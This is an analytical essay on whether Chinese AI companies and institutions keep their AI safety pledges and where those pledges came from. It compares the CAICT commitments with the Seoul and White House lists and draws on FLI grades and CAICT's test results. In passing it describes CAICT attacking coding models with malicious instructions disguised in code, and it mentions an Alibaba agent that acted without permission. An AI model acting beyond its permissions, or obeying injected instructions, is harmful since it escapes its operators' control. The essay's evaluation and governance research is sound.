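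Researchers at the Fudan centre see the plan as much more important. *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao Xu et al., 2026) puts it at the centre of China's efforts and argues that AI governance has moved from principles to institutions and projects since the plan came out. The researchers have an interest in this conclusion because their centre opened at the same conference. Some of their evidence, such as the 2024 UN resolution on capacity building, is also older than the plan.

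| What the drafters wanted | What followed | Would it have happened anyway? |
|---|---|---|
| A UN scientific panel and global dialogue | The UN created a panel of 40 experts, and the dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026 | Probably, because UN members had agreed to create both in 2024 |
| Open-source cooperation | Developers in Singapore and Uganda built local-language models on Alibaba's Qwen | Probably, because Alibaba was already releasing its models |
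| Help for developing countries | Training places and regional centres | Probably, because China had announced a capacity-building plan in 2024 |
| International cooperation on safety | Chinese and Southeast Asian ministers agreed to promote an AI safety network | Less clear |

The planning ministry's cooperation plan of July 2026 comes closest to putting the Action Plan into practice, because it covers many of the same topics and government departments back it. Xinhua's *AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan Released* (2026) lists safety governance seventh of the eight initiatives. Alongside the cooperation plan, the ministry released ten stories about China's AI projects abroad, titled *AI from China Benefits the World*, so it was plainly trying to improve China's image as well as to organise the work.

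The two readings are therefore compatible. Chinese institutions are carrying out much of what the plan describes, mostly through other documents and often because they already intended to. This work is also a message to developing countries, and probably a more persuasive one than the plan, since a Ugandan developer who uses a free Chinese model can see the benefit without reading a governance document.

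But safety is secondary in both the message and the work. Yao Xu and colleagues want China to cooperate on AI safety, but also to "clearly place 'development' at the center of AI governance" and to keep security concerns from dominating it.

The Action Plan is thus written for foreigners, but it fits poorly with the suspicion that China talks about AI safety to reassure the West. It best suits governments that want computing power, training and a say in the rules, and most of them have little reason to be impressed by warnings about runaway AI. Much of the plan also goes beyond signalling in the strict sense, because Beijing wants these governments to think well of China and also to join organisations, support it at the UN and adopt Chinese technology.

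The planned safety network with Southeast Asia is the main exception. Yao Xu and colleagues report that it would cover safety assessments of algorithms, early warning of risks from models, deepfake detection and emergency coordination. These measures are close to the provisions of point 10, and they involve named governments that could notice if the measures were not carried out. So far the ministers have agreed only to promote the network's launch. If it starts testing models and sharing the results, the safety part of the Action Plan will have had at least one practical use.

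## Have the companies done what they pledged?

Outsiders can only partly confirm whether the companies have kept their pledges. Most of the companies that signed the 2024 Commitments have told CAICT about their safety practices, but CAICT pooled their answers, which makes it hard to check any one company. The Seoul Commitments are easier to check, and none of the three Chinese signatories appears to have published the safety framework it promised.

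### The six promises of 2024

CAICT's January 2026 report names some of the signatories and describes what they do. CAICT picked these examples to show good practice, so they don't show which companies do nothing. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a less friendly source. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, asked seven experts to grade nine developers from A to F, using public evidence and survey answers up to 3 June 2026. One grader was Zeng Yi, whom CnAISDA also lists among its experts. Only three of the nine developers signed the 2024 Commitments: DeepSeek, Alibaba (through its cloud business) and Zhipu (now called Z.ai).

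The most visible evidence of action is on the first promise, to set up safety teams and manage risk. Tencent and Alibaba have set up bodies to govern AI safety, and China Mobile has issued internal guidelines on the risks of AI infrastructure, services and applications. The institute's reviewers gave Alibaba and Zhipu a little credit for having dedicated safety teams. But these teams may not have much power. CAICT warns that AI safety in large companies usually belongs to one business department, which struggles to coordinate the IT, research and legal departments. The promised risk baselines are harder to find. Alibaba has set compliance points for personal information, content, model security and intellectual property, mostly things a Chinese regulator would ask about.

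Signatories were testing their models in some way, because Chinese law already required a safety assessment before a public chatbot's release. It is less clear whether they have experts attack each model, as the second promise says. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu all got an F for risk assessment in July 2026, when the reviewers found little or nothing of substance to assess. But a company could keep the promise and still get an F, because the institute was looking for tests of dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks, while the promise singles out performance in fields like healthcare, finance and law.

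Outsiders have the least evidence about the third promise, on protecting data. Ant worked with researchers at Tsinghua and Nanyang Technological University on a method for finding violent, discriminatory or sensitive entries in a model's vocabulary. The research is useful, but customers can't learn from it whether Ant encrypts business data. The problem also exists outside China. The Future of Life Institute does not grade any company's spending on protecting its models from theft, because companies rarely disclose it.

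There is slightly more evidence on the fourth promise, which covers infrastructure. According to CAICT, iFlytek audits the code of its training platform and model services and runs penetration tests on them, looking for flaws that would let an intruder in. A Tencent laboratory built a tool that checks 30 kinds of AI software component for known vulnerabilities.

The fifth promise, on transparency, should be the easiest to check. Reviewers found Alibaba more open than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave, and credited it with properly addressing an incident in which an agent acted without permission. Alibaba, Zhipu and DeepSeek do not publish detailed accounts of how their models should behave, but nor do Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral. The promise requires only a general description of the model and its risks.

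On the sixth promise, frontier safety research, the institute credited Zhipu with some research that the company had built into its products. All three Chinese companies got an F for "existential safety", meaning their preparations for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Meta, xAI and Mistral got the same grade, and no company scored above a D+.

### What 18 companies disclosed

In July 2025, 18 companies disclosed how they were carrying out the 2024 Commitments, and CAICT published the results on a website as 43 typical practices. Topics include safety team structure, risk plans, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and incident response. Concordia AI found the summaries "relatively generic" and learned little from them about individual companies.

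Participation was fairly good. Eighteen of the 22 signatories took part, and only five of the 22 were new, so at least 13 of the original 17 must have been among them. The content is much thinner. One practice from each company for each of the six promises would have made 108, but CAICT published 43, or about seven per promise. A reader can therefore learn that some company has, say, a procedure for handling incidents, but not whether it is Baidu, Huawei or both.

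The disclosures are also self-reported. CAICT proposes that the industry use its pledges, controlled trials and outside partners to test whether companies' disclosures are true and their measures work. In January 2026, it still described this testing as future work.

The pledge has nevertheless brought its signatories some credit abroad. The Future of Life Institute reports that developers without a safety framework got slightly higher marks if they had signed relevant commitments, though one reviewer dismissed these commitments as "generic and used only as a reference". A foreign grader may thus give a Chinese company slightly higher marks for signing, whether or not the company had foreigners in mind or changed anything.

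### Did DeepSeek drop out?

In AI Frontiers, Singer and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek was among several key companies "conspicuously absent from the second round of commitments". A critic called this highly misleading. The critic said that there had been no second signing, only a plan for future work, and that DeepSeek had already disclosed in July 2025 how it was carrying out the first pledge.

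CAICT's publications mostly support the critic about the signing. Its July 2025 notice says that CAICT released the revised pledge together with representatives of Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and an institute under the industry ministry, but it lists no company signatures. CAICT's January 2026 report still counts 22 signatories for the 2024 text and gives no number for the 2025 one. DeepSeek appears never to have left, since the original 17 companies and the five new ones add up to 22.

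The critic was wrong on a smaller point, because the 2025 text is a full pledge with seven commitments, not just a work plan. It is also unclear whether DeepSeek disclosed anything. CAICT says 18 companies did but does not name them in its report, and DeepSeek could be one of the four that did not. The Future of Life Institute doesn't settle the matter either. It puts the 2025 text under DeepSeek's name but says DeepSeek signed CAICT's commitments in 2024.

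The disagreement affects how to read DeepSeek's motives. The main addition in 2025 was a promise of international cooperation, so refusing to sign that version might have meant that DeepSeek cared little about foreign opinion. But if nobody asked DeepSeek to sign again, its supposed absence is not evidence about its motives.

### CAICT's tests of coding models

CAICT also tests models itself. In July 2025 it released safety evaluations of 15 models from three signatories: nine of Alibaba's Qwen models, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. Jeff Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, summarised the results in *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), published in his newsletter, ChinAI.

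| CAICT's rating | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Controllable risk | 1 | 7% |
| Low risk | 3 | 20% |
| Medium risk | 9 | 60% |
| High risk | 2 | 13% |

These tests measured how safely the models write code. CAICT says its benchmark for coding models has more than 15,000 test items in nine programming languages and uses 13 methods of attack. It took pieces of real open-source software and added malicious instructions in various disguises. A "high risk" rating therefore probably means that an attacker could easily get harmful or insecure code out of the model. It does not measure whether the model would resist being shut down or help someone make a weapon.

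The 2024 Commitments call for companies to test their models but set no minimum result, so a high-risk rating doesn't break them. Still, signing did not guarantee safe products, since nearly three-quarters of the models got a medium or high rating seven months after their developers had signed.

CAICT usually spares companies this kind of embarrassment. Ding found that it had anonymised most of the results in the report he was translating. For example, CAICT wrote that harmful output from "a domestic reasoning large model released in 2025" rose by 200% when testers tried to provoke it. It did name DeepSeek's R1 in a milder finding from a joint test with Ant, in which 6% of the model's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories. Anonymity makes the results much less useful to a customer choosing between models, but CAICT may have to offer it to get results at all, since it relies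 on AIIA to bring companies into its tests.

The publicity for these tests doesn't look like an effort to impress foreigners. Ding, who reviews Chinese safety evaluations for English-speaking readers, first concluded that CAICT's benchmark had narrowed to concentrate on hallucinations, the false statements that models make up. He later corrected himself because he had missed the detailed tests of coding models. If a specialist who reads Chinese can overlook them, CAICT can't have promoted them much abroad.

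For 2026, CAICT invited companies to register for a new round in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publicise the results. The listed tests included coding models, AI smartphones and automated tests by agents. Certificates should make individual companies easier to identify, since a certificate is of little use unless it names the company. However, registration is voluntary, and companies with weak models have a good reason not to register.

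### The missing Seoul frameworks

Compliance with the Seoul Commitments is easier to check, because each signatory promised to publish a document. Zhipu signed in May 2024, and MiniMax and 01.AI signed shortly before the deadline, which was the Paris summit in February 2025.

Zhipu still had no published framework in June 2026, more than two years after it signed the Seoul Commitments. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's indicator sheet on the commitments described Zhipu's framework as published and partly implemented, but the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), released in December, lists "No safety framework publicly found" for Zhipu. The index also advised Zhipu to "publicize the full safety framework", so Zhipu may have had an internal document and told the institute about it. By July 2026 the institute had changed the entry on the indicator sheet to "not published".

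METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists MiniMax, 01.AI and Zhipu among the signatories that have yet to publish a framework. Its list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, is the best source on MiniMax and 01.AI, but it is undated, and either company could have published a framework since the last update.

Many foreign signatories have not done much better. METR also lists Mistral, Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute as having no framework. Of the 20 signatories, 12 had published one, which means 12 of the 17 from outside China and none of the three from China. If the eight without a framework were a random selection from the 20, the chance that all three Chinese companies would be among them is

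C(8, 3) ÷ C(20, 3) = 56 ÷ 1,140 = 4.9%

The poor Chinese record is probably not just bad luck, though three companies are a very small sample. Late signing doesn't fully explain it either, because METR lists frameworks for Nvidia and Magic, which joined on the same day as MiniMax and 01.AI.

Domestic law may explain part of the difference. California now requires large developers of advanced AI to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and the Future of Life Institute links a recent round of new and updated frameworks to American and European deadlines. China has no such requirement. But Meta and several others published their frameworks before California passed its law, so the law better explains why they keep the frameworks up to date than why they wrote them.

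Besides publishing a framework, the companies promised to stop if a model's risks stay too high. Unlike Zhipu, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have published frameworks. But the institute found that all four had since weakened or voided their pledges to pause, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do.

Between the two editions, the grades of the Chinese companies mostly fell.

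| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety frameworks, December 2025 | Safety frameworks, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | D | D- | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F |

These changes are limited evidence because the institute changed some of the reviewers and added two indicators, and each expert decides how much weight to give each piece of evidence. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed the Seoul Commitments, so they have not broken a pledge by lacking frameworks. The American company xAI and the French company Mistral also got an F overall in 2026.

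### Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests

Shanghai AI Laboratory has done much more in public than any of these companies. In 2024 its director, Zhou Bowen, proposed setting yellow lines as warnings in addition to red lines. A year later the laboratory had its framework and had tested 18 models against it. According to Concordia AI, the dangers included familiar ones such as cyberattack, as well as persuasion and manipulation, and uncontrolled AI research by AI systems.

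The laboratory ran tests, which take more work than signing a pledge, and did so again for version 1.5. If it had only wanted to look concerned, it could have stopped after publishing the framework.

AI Frontiers reports that the laboratory used Inspect, testing software from Britain's AI safety institute, and that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, remarked on how similar the laboratory's work was becoming to British and American evaluations. Using Inspect is weak evidence that the laboratory wanted to please foreigners, since it also saved the laboratory from writing its own software. But it makes the results easier for foreigners to check and compare.

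None of this shows that Chinese companies are keeping their promises. The laboratory signed neither pledge. Its tests would be stronger evidence about a company if the company had run them before releasing a model and then delayed the release because of the results.

### How well do American companies keep their pledges?

The Chinese record is hard to judge without knowing how often companies keep voluntary AI pledges in general. The closest comparison is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). It used a detailed scoring guide to rate leading AI companies on the eight commitments they made in 2023, based on what each company had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%.

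Nobody has scored the 22 Chinese signatories in the same way, so there is no basis for saying they do better or worse. CAICT's pooled disclosures would make such a study difficult, and the Chinese promises are vaguer and so easier to keep. The Future of Life Institute's two sets of grades aren't a substitute, because the institute judges companies by its own standards, not the text of the 2024 Commitments.

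The comparison is still very useful for judging audience, because the companies made their pledges to the American government and most of them are American. Few people would explain their poor scores by saying the pledges were meant for foreigners. Large gaps between promise and practice are evidently normal even when a company makes its promise to its own government, so finding one in China is very weak evidence of whom a pledge was meant for.

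### Other reasons for a gap

Some companies may not know how to do what they promised. CAICT says that methods for identifying and testing AI risks are seriously inadequate, and that developers find it hard to turn abstract principles into practical requirements. It also says the industry has no agreed safety benchmark, so different organisations' results are hard to compare. A company could therefore sign sincerely, appoint a team and still have little to show a year later.

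A company that keeps its safety work secret can look like one that has done none. A developer may keep its red-team results private because publishing them would help attackers or competitors, or embarrass it in front of customers. The Future of Life Institute admits that it struggles to tell poor transparency from poor practice. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not answer its survey in 2026, so they missed a chance to describe any work that outsiders can't see.

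Chinese companies must also report some problems to the Chinese authorities. The 2023 rules on generative AI require a provider that finds illegal content to remove it, correct the model and report the matter. The rules on deepfakes contain a similar duty. OpenAI, by contrast, told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident. In the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, the institute commended some of the practices that Chinese regulation requires, and said they made Chinese companies more accountable than Western ones on some points.

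These reports mostly concern forbidden content, so they are a poor substitute for tests of catastrophic risks. In an interview quoted by ChinAI, Zhang Linghan, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, says that China does not require regular red-teaming of the most advanced AI and relies mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and "timely reporting to the government". A foreign reader who sees no published test results therefore cannot tell whether a company has reported something to the regulator or has done no tests.

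### What would point to a foreign audience?

In the available record, the companies have mostly done better on duties that only a Chinese ministry checks than on things foreigners can see, such as publishing an English safety framework in time for a summit or answering foreign surveys. We would expect the opposite if they had pledged mainly to impress foreigners.

| Step | Who can check it most easily | Record |
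|---|---|---|
| Pass a safety assessment and register a public model | Internet regulator | Compulsory; 302 systems by the start of 2025 |
| Tell CAICT about work on the 2024 Commitments | CAICT | 18 of 22 signatories |
| Publish the framework promised in Seoul | Anyone, including foreigners | None of 3 signatories, on the latest evidence |
| Answer the Future of Life Institute's survey | The institute, which publishes the answers | 1 of 3 Chinese companies, in both 2025 and 2026 |

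This is moderate evidence that Chinese companies care more about Chinese institutions than about foreign critics. It would be stronger if the steps were equally difficult. The law requires companies to register public models, and sending CAICT a general description of a safety team takes far less work than deciding at what point a model becomes too dangerous to release. The rows also cover different companies. The best test would be whether MiniMax, 01.AI and Zhipu, which signed both pledges, reported to CAICT while ignoring the Seoul deadline, but CAICT's report does not name the companies that disclosed.

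Zhipu comes closest to doing what foreign signalling predicts. It was the first Chinese company to sign the Seoul Commitments and the only Chinese developer to answer the institute's survey in either edition. It has agreed to let outside evaluators publish their findings about its models without censorship. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. No leader of any other company in the 2026 index signed the statement.

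All of these steps are easy to see from abroad, and most of them take little effort. But Zhipu has not published a safety framework, which would be the most obvious step. Reviewers criticise several American frameworks for vague thresholds and weak oversight, so Zhipu could easily have published an equally vague one and got credit for keeping its word. If foreign approval were its main reason for signing, it would probably have done so by now.

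## Do the documents come from foreign models or from earlier Chinese work?

The 2024 Commitments draw on both foreign models and earlier Chinese work. The promises on red-teaming and transparency resemble a list that the White House published in 2023 and the Seoul signatories later adopted. The promises on data and infrastructure continue work that CAICT began in 2018. The Commitments' origins are the easiest to trace of any of the Chinese documents, because there is an obvious foreign counterpart and the alliance that drafted them had already drafted an earlier pledge.

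### The two pledges compared

The table sets the English text from the China AI Industry Alliance beside the Seoul text from the UK government.

| Subject | 2024 Commitments | Seoul Commitments | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Explain a model's "capabilities, applicable fields, and limitations" | Report "capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use" | Very close |
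| Social challenges | Help with "the most pressing challenges faced by society" | Help with "the world's greatest challenges" | Close |
| Red-teaming | Specialists attack each model before release or update | Insiders and outsiders attack models to find "severe and novel threats" | Same method, different targets |
| Governance structures | Name a leader and set up safety teams | Assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources | Similar |
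| Research | Study bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots | Give priority to research on societal risks | Partial |
| Data security | Guard against poisoned data and leaks | Protect unreleased model weights | Mostly different |
| Infrastructure | Monitor systems, run penetration tests, plan for incidents | Reward outsiders who report weaknesses | Mostly different |
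| Open source | Take suitable precautions | Nothing specific | None |
| Severe risk | Set "realistic" baselines | Set thresholds, and halt if risks stay above them | None |

The transparency promises match those in foreign pledges so closely partly because of the translation. 安全内参's Chinese text of the 2025 version has "functions" where the English has "capabilities", the usual word in foreign pledges.

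Red-teaming has the opposite problem, because the same word covers different work. CAICT explained the term in *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024), a report on AI risk for Chinese industry published the same month as the pledge. In the report, a red team looks for hidden flaws in source code and outside software libraries and attacks the model with misleading inputs, while a "blue team" defends the system. A company could do all of this without testing whether its model would help someone make a weapon, the kind of threat the Seoul signatories had in mind.

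The similarity on governance is weak evidence of borrowing, since almost any company that took on a new legal or technical risk would put somebody in charge of it. The Seoul signatories also agreed to give their home governments, where appropriate, details they could not publish, but the Chinese pledge does not mention the government, probably because the internet regulator already had access to public models by law.

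### Singer's case for borrowing

In January 2025, five weeks after the Chinese pledge came out, Singer argued that its promises were similar enough to the Seoul Commitments, in "sometimes identical language", to give good reason to believe it was "directly inspired by Seoul". He also noted that the people behind the Seoul Commitments had approached Chinese companies before the summit, so some later signatories of the Chinese pledge may have seen or discussed the terms. Zhipu had certainly seen them, because it signed the Seoul Commitments.

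CAICT's staff also knew the terms, since their December 2024 report describes both the "risk thresholds" and the promise to halt. They wrote that they had drawn widely on international action, the efforts of other economies and industry practice, and 11 of the report's 21 footnotes cite foreign websites. The claim of borrowing therefore passes its hoop test, because the foreign source was available and CAICT had read it, but this does not show which sentences of the pledge came from that source.

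CAICT acknowledged foreign models more directly when it asked the signatories to report on their progress. Concordia AI found that the request cited two company safety frameworks, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and encouraged signatories to share their own risk evaluation methods. This is nearly conclusive evidence of borrowing, but only in how companies were to carry out the pledge. CAICT could have written the promises first and looked for foreign examples afterwards.

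Singer also saw the pledge as another case of China launching its own project, described in what he called "Party-speak", before joining an international one. Ten days after his article appeared, MiniMax and 01.AI joined the Seoul Commitments, which fits this pattern.

But 14 of the 17 original signatories of the Chinese pledge have not joined, and Zhipu signed the two pledges in the reverse order. His other example, the Global AI Governance Initiative, was probably timed for the Belt and Road Forum rather than Bletchley. The pattern may well describe how some Chinese officials think about foreign schemes, but very few cases support it.

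### The list behind the Seoul Commitments

Part of the Seoul text itself came from an American document. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (September 2023) set out eight promises for AI companies, ranging from red-teaming, sharing information and protecting model weights to using AI to address "society's greatest challenges". The Seoul signatories affirmed the same eight as "current best practices", in the same order and often in the same words. The UK government said in its press release that the Seoul pledge built on the American one and on the G7's Hiroshima Code of Conduct.

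A Chinese drafter could therefore have produced a text resembling the Seoul Commitments without using them. CAICT also knew the American pledge and reported that 16 companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Apple, had signed it by November 2024. In two places the Chinese pledge is slightly closer to the American text than to the Seoul one. It refers to challenges faced by "society" where the Seoul text has "the world", and it names bias and discrimination, which the Seoul text covers only under the general category of societal risks.

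Neither detail is strong evidence. "Society" is an ordinary word, and the alliance had promised to avoid "bias or discrimination" in its 2019 draft pledge, according to New America's translation.

The order of the items is more useful evidence. Eight items can be arranged in 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 40,320 ways, so two independent authors who picked the same eight would be very unlikely to list them in the same order by chance. The table applies the same calculation to two other pairs of texts.

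| Later text | Earlier text | Items that match | Chance of the same order at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best practices in the Seoul Commitments (2024) | White House list (2023) | 8 of 8 | 1 in 40,320 |
| Principles in CAICT's risk report (2024) | Principles in the alliance's draft pledge (2019) | 5 of 5 | 1 in 120 |
| 2024 Commitments | White House list (2023) | 4 of 8 | 1 in 24 |

The four matches in the last row are red-teaming, disclosure of what a model can do, research on bias, and help with society's challenges. They appear in the same order in all three pledges.

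The order of the four items is some evidence that the drafters worked from the foreign list, but not strong evidence, because people don't arrange promises at random. A drafter who had never seen the American list might still put testing before disclosure and save the noble aims for the end. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a borrower would keep the order 90% of the time and an independent drafter would arrive at it 30% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 3, and an analyst who started at 50% would move to 75% in favour of borrowing. Even if the drafters did borrow the list, we can't tell from the order whether they found it in the American text or the Seoul one.

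### Copied wording and common vocabulary

The shared phrase "life cycle" is weak evidence of copying. The Seoul signatories promised to assess risks "across the AI lifecycle", and the Chinese signatories promised to manage them throughout the "development and deployment life cycle". But the alliance's 2019 draft already called for companies to keep their systems safe and controllable "throughout their lifecycle", and a Chinese government committee used the same idea in 2021. Engineers in many countries also describe products this way.

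The word "baseline" is also weak evidence of a foreign source. It appears in the first promise of the Chinese pledge, and CAICT also used it when describing a Singaporean toolkit for testing models against risk baselines. But computer security specialists use the word constantly, so CAICT had no need to get it from Singapore.

The Chinese preamble of the 2025 version almost certainly takes a phrase from the Global AI Governance Initiative or from a text that repeated it. In the preamble, the signatories recognise that AI brings 难以预知的各种风险挑战 ("all kinds of risks and challenges that are hard to foresee"). The Initiative, as CAICT quotes it, has 难以预知的各种风险和复杂挑战, which adds only "and complex". The first nine characters are identical, though another author could easily have expressed the thought in other words, such as "uncertain dangers".

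The clearest case of copied wording in the Chinese text thus has a Chinese source. This fits Singer's view that the drafters put foreign ideas into official Chinese language, but it fits equally well with the view that they started with official language and added some foreign practices they found useful.

### What CAICT left out

The largest differences between the two pledges are that the Chinese one has no thresholds and no promise to halt. CAICT had described both features in its own report, so it knew about them and could have left them out while borrowing other parts. Their absence therefore does not show that the Chinese text developed separately, although it is sometimes taken as a sign of that.

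In the same report, CAICT's staff advised organisations to consider delaying or cancelling an AI system's deployment if a high-priority risk would have a large effect on a particular use and could not be reduced soon. This is weaker than the Seoul promise because it covers deployment but not development, and because it lets each organisation decide how much risk is acceptable and revise that level as circumstances change. CAICT also wrote that removing all risk was neither technically possible nor worth attempting.

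Singer's explanation is that the government wanted to use AI to strengthen the economy and to show that it would not overregulate, after its earlier crackdown on technology companies. Red lines could have looked too restrictive. Another possible reason is that CAICT might have got fewer signatures if it had insisted on a promise to halt, which only Zhipu among the 17 signatories had already accepted.

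A smaller omission from the Chinese pledge is tools that help users recognise AI-generated pictures and sound, which the American and Seoul lists both include. They were probably left out because regulators already required AI content to be labelled, so a voluntary promise would have added little. CAICT's January 2026 report treated this labelling as part of complying with the rules on generative AI.

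### The earlier Chinese work

CAICT's additions are better evidence of independent development than its omissions, because the additions match older Chinese texts. CAICT's 2018 white paper on AI security, translated by DigiChina, divided the subject into risks, applications and management. Its list of risks began with flaws and backdoors in network infrastructure and in the software used to build AI, followed by biased training data, unauthorised tampering, leaks of private information, and algorithms that nobody can explain. The third and fourth promises of the 2024 Commitments address many of the same risks.

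CAICT's 2019 white paper on AI data security built on the 2018 one and ended with recommendations on laws, regulation, standards, technical methods and training. The promise to protect training data therefore had Chinese precedents at least five years before the Seoul summit.

The alliance's 2019 draft pledge is the closest Chinese predecessor of the 2024 Commitments in form. It had 18 articles, and members were to discipline themselves, assess the risks of their systems and "accept society's supervision". People had to be able to take over a system promptly, to avoid the effects of losing control of it. The draft also encouraged open source as a way to share the benefits of AI, but did not treat it as something that needed precautions. It did not mention red-teaming or ask companies to tell the public where a model falls short, which are the parts of the later pledge that most resemble the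 foreign lists.

The 2019 draft also helps to explain the seventh promise, which CAICT added in 2025. The second half of that promise, on public education, skills training and the "intelligence divide", follows two articles of the draft, under which members were to narrow the "intelligence gap", teach the public about AI and retrain people whose jobs it had replaced. The promise therefore draws partly on earlier Chinese work, although its subject is international cooperation and it looks like the part of the pledge most obviously meant for foreigners.

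Two years later, the committee that Xue Lan chaired issued its ethical norms for AI. China Justice Observer's *China Issues Code of Ethics for New-Generation AI* (2021) describes six basic norms, meant to apply throughout an AI system's life. The opening lines, in AGORA's *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021), name the national AI development plan and an earlier set of Chinese governance principles as the basis. The committee set no penalties and did not explain how the norms would be enforced, according to CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021). Voluntary, general promises were thus established in China before any foreign government held an AI safety summit.

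CAICT's December 2024 report names another predecessor, its *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which CAICT wrote with a research arm of the retailer JD. CAICT said it was continuing this work and listed five guiding principles: control, transparency, privacy, clear responsibility and diversity. The alliance had used the same five principles, in the same order, in 2019.

Some practical work also came before Seoul. In December 2023 the alliance prepared a committee on safety governance, and CAICT released a system for managing AI risks. In April 2024, a month before the summit, they launched their safety benchmark, which then had more than 500,000 test inputs and over 80 prompt templates for attacking a model. The Seoul Commitments can't have inspired either project, though the White House list could have, since it was already public.

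However, the early Chinese work also showed foreign influence. In 2018 CAICT mentioned the Asilomar Principles, 23 principles that researchers had agreed in California the year before, and recommended drawing on the European Union's data protection law. For sensors, chips and algorithms, it urged China to import technology, absorb it and "re-innovate". CAICT seems to have done much the same with the pledge.

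"Independent development" is therefore a matter of degree. The pledge's data and infrastructure promises come from a Chinese line of work that was already six years old and had itself drawn on foreign ideas. An analyst who went back far enough could find a foreign source for nearly anything in the pledge, just as one could trace parts of the Seoul text to older work on computer security.

### Shanghai AI Laboratory's mixed case

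The risk framework from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI draws on foreign methods more openly than the pledge does. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) had already set out the laboratory's "yellow line", a warning that comes before a red line, and described it as meant to "complement and extend" assessment frameworks such as Anthropic's responsible scaling policies. Models above the yellow line would need stricter safeguards, and those below it only basic tests.

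An explicit statement like this is much stronger evidence than similar wording, because it shows that the researchers knew Anthropic's approach and deliberately built on it.

Some of the tests are foreign as well. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* reports that the framework prescribes WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench, two sets of biology questions developed in the United States, to check whether a model makes it easier to obtain and spread harmful biological agents. Crossing a red line can lead to restrictions on a model's further development or public release. This Chinese framework therefore includes the idea of halting, which CAICT left out of the industry pledge, though no company had to sign the framework.

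The justification for the framework is more Chinese. The "AI-45° Law" in the paper's title is not legislation. The researchers picture a graph with a model's capability on one axis and its safety on the other. If safety keeps pace with capability, the model moves along a line at 45 degrees:

safety = capability

The paper's rule that a model that becomes 20% more capable should also become 20% safer is close to an older official formula, which gives equal weight to development and safety. The laboratory also wrote in its July 2025 technical report that it wanted to foster "beneficial, safe, and fair" AI. Officials use the same three adjectives in the same order, and CAICT used their Chinese equivalents in its notice on the revised pledge that month. A Chinese official would notice the phrase, which a foreign biologist reading the report would probably miss.

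Nobody has a common unit for capability and safety, so a developer cannot use the framework's 45-degree line to judge whether a particular model is safe enough. A developer can use the yellow and red lines for this, at least roughly, because researchers can attach them to test scores. A laboratory would use the method with foreign roots from day to day, and the doctrine explains why a country that wants rapid AI development should adopt that method.

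The researchers may believe the doctrine, so it would be wrong to treat it as mere rhetoric. Engineers anywhere could also decide that safety should keep up with capability without drawing on a Chinese slogan.

In November 2026 Concordia AI published *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which applied the same general form to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Five of the contributors work at Concordia AI and three at Zhipu. Unlike the Seoul text, the 2024 Commitments have a clause specifically on open source, so Chinese authors were extending a type of document with foreign roots to a Chinese priority. They also had a Chinese precedent by then, the Shanghai framework, which Concordia AI had helped to write.

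Zhipu, which helped write the joint framework, had promised in Seoul to publish a framework but had not done so by June 2026. Helping to write the joint framework does not commit Zhipu to following it. If Zhipu applies it to its own models, it will have partly kept its Seoul promise, about two years late.

### What the source implies about the audience

If CAICT did take ideas from Seoul and present them as a Chinese initiative, it was probably writing for Chinese readers. Foreigners would have been more impressed by an announcement that 17 Chinese companies had accepted the Seoul Commitments. The official Chinese phrases in the preamble were of little use to them, but officials and companies in China could tell from those phrases that the pledge agreed with the leadership's policy and was safe to support.

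There is some evidence of this kind of relabelling. In its January 2026 report, CAICT put the Chinese pledge before the Seoul one, although the Seoul text was seven months older, and did not suggest that one had influenced the other. In the preface it stressed its own earlier reports and "local industry practice", whereas a year earlier it had also credited international experience.

But CAICT's failure to credit Seoul in the pledge itself means little, because pledges rarely cite their sources. The Seoul text repeats all eight of the White House's promises without crediting them either. CAICT also didn't hide foreign methods from Chinese readers, as an institute embarrassed about borrowing would have done. The 2026 report recommends practices from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and IBM by name.

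CAICT kept the parts of the Seoul Commitments that a Chinese company could hand to an engineering team, but it left out the promise to halt, which many foreign safety researchers valued most. Yoshua Bengio singled out that promise for praise on the day the commitments were announced. Because CAICT's pledge had no penalties, it could have included a similar promise with little immediate consequence, and foreigners would have noticed. The omission is hard to explain if the pledge was mainly meant to impress them.

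Chinese companies also had a reason to read the text closely. Singer points out that the alliance's recommendations and pledge of 2019 and 2020 became a foundation for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that remembered this in December 2024 would have known that a voluntary promise to the same alliance might become a legal duty. It would therefore have had good reason to object to a clause on halting before signing the text.
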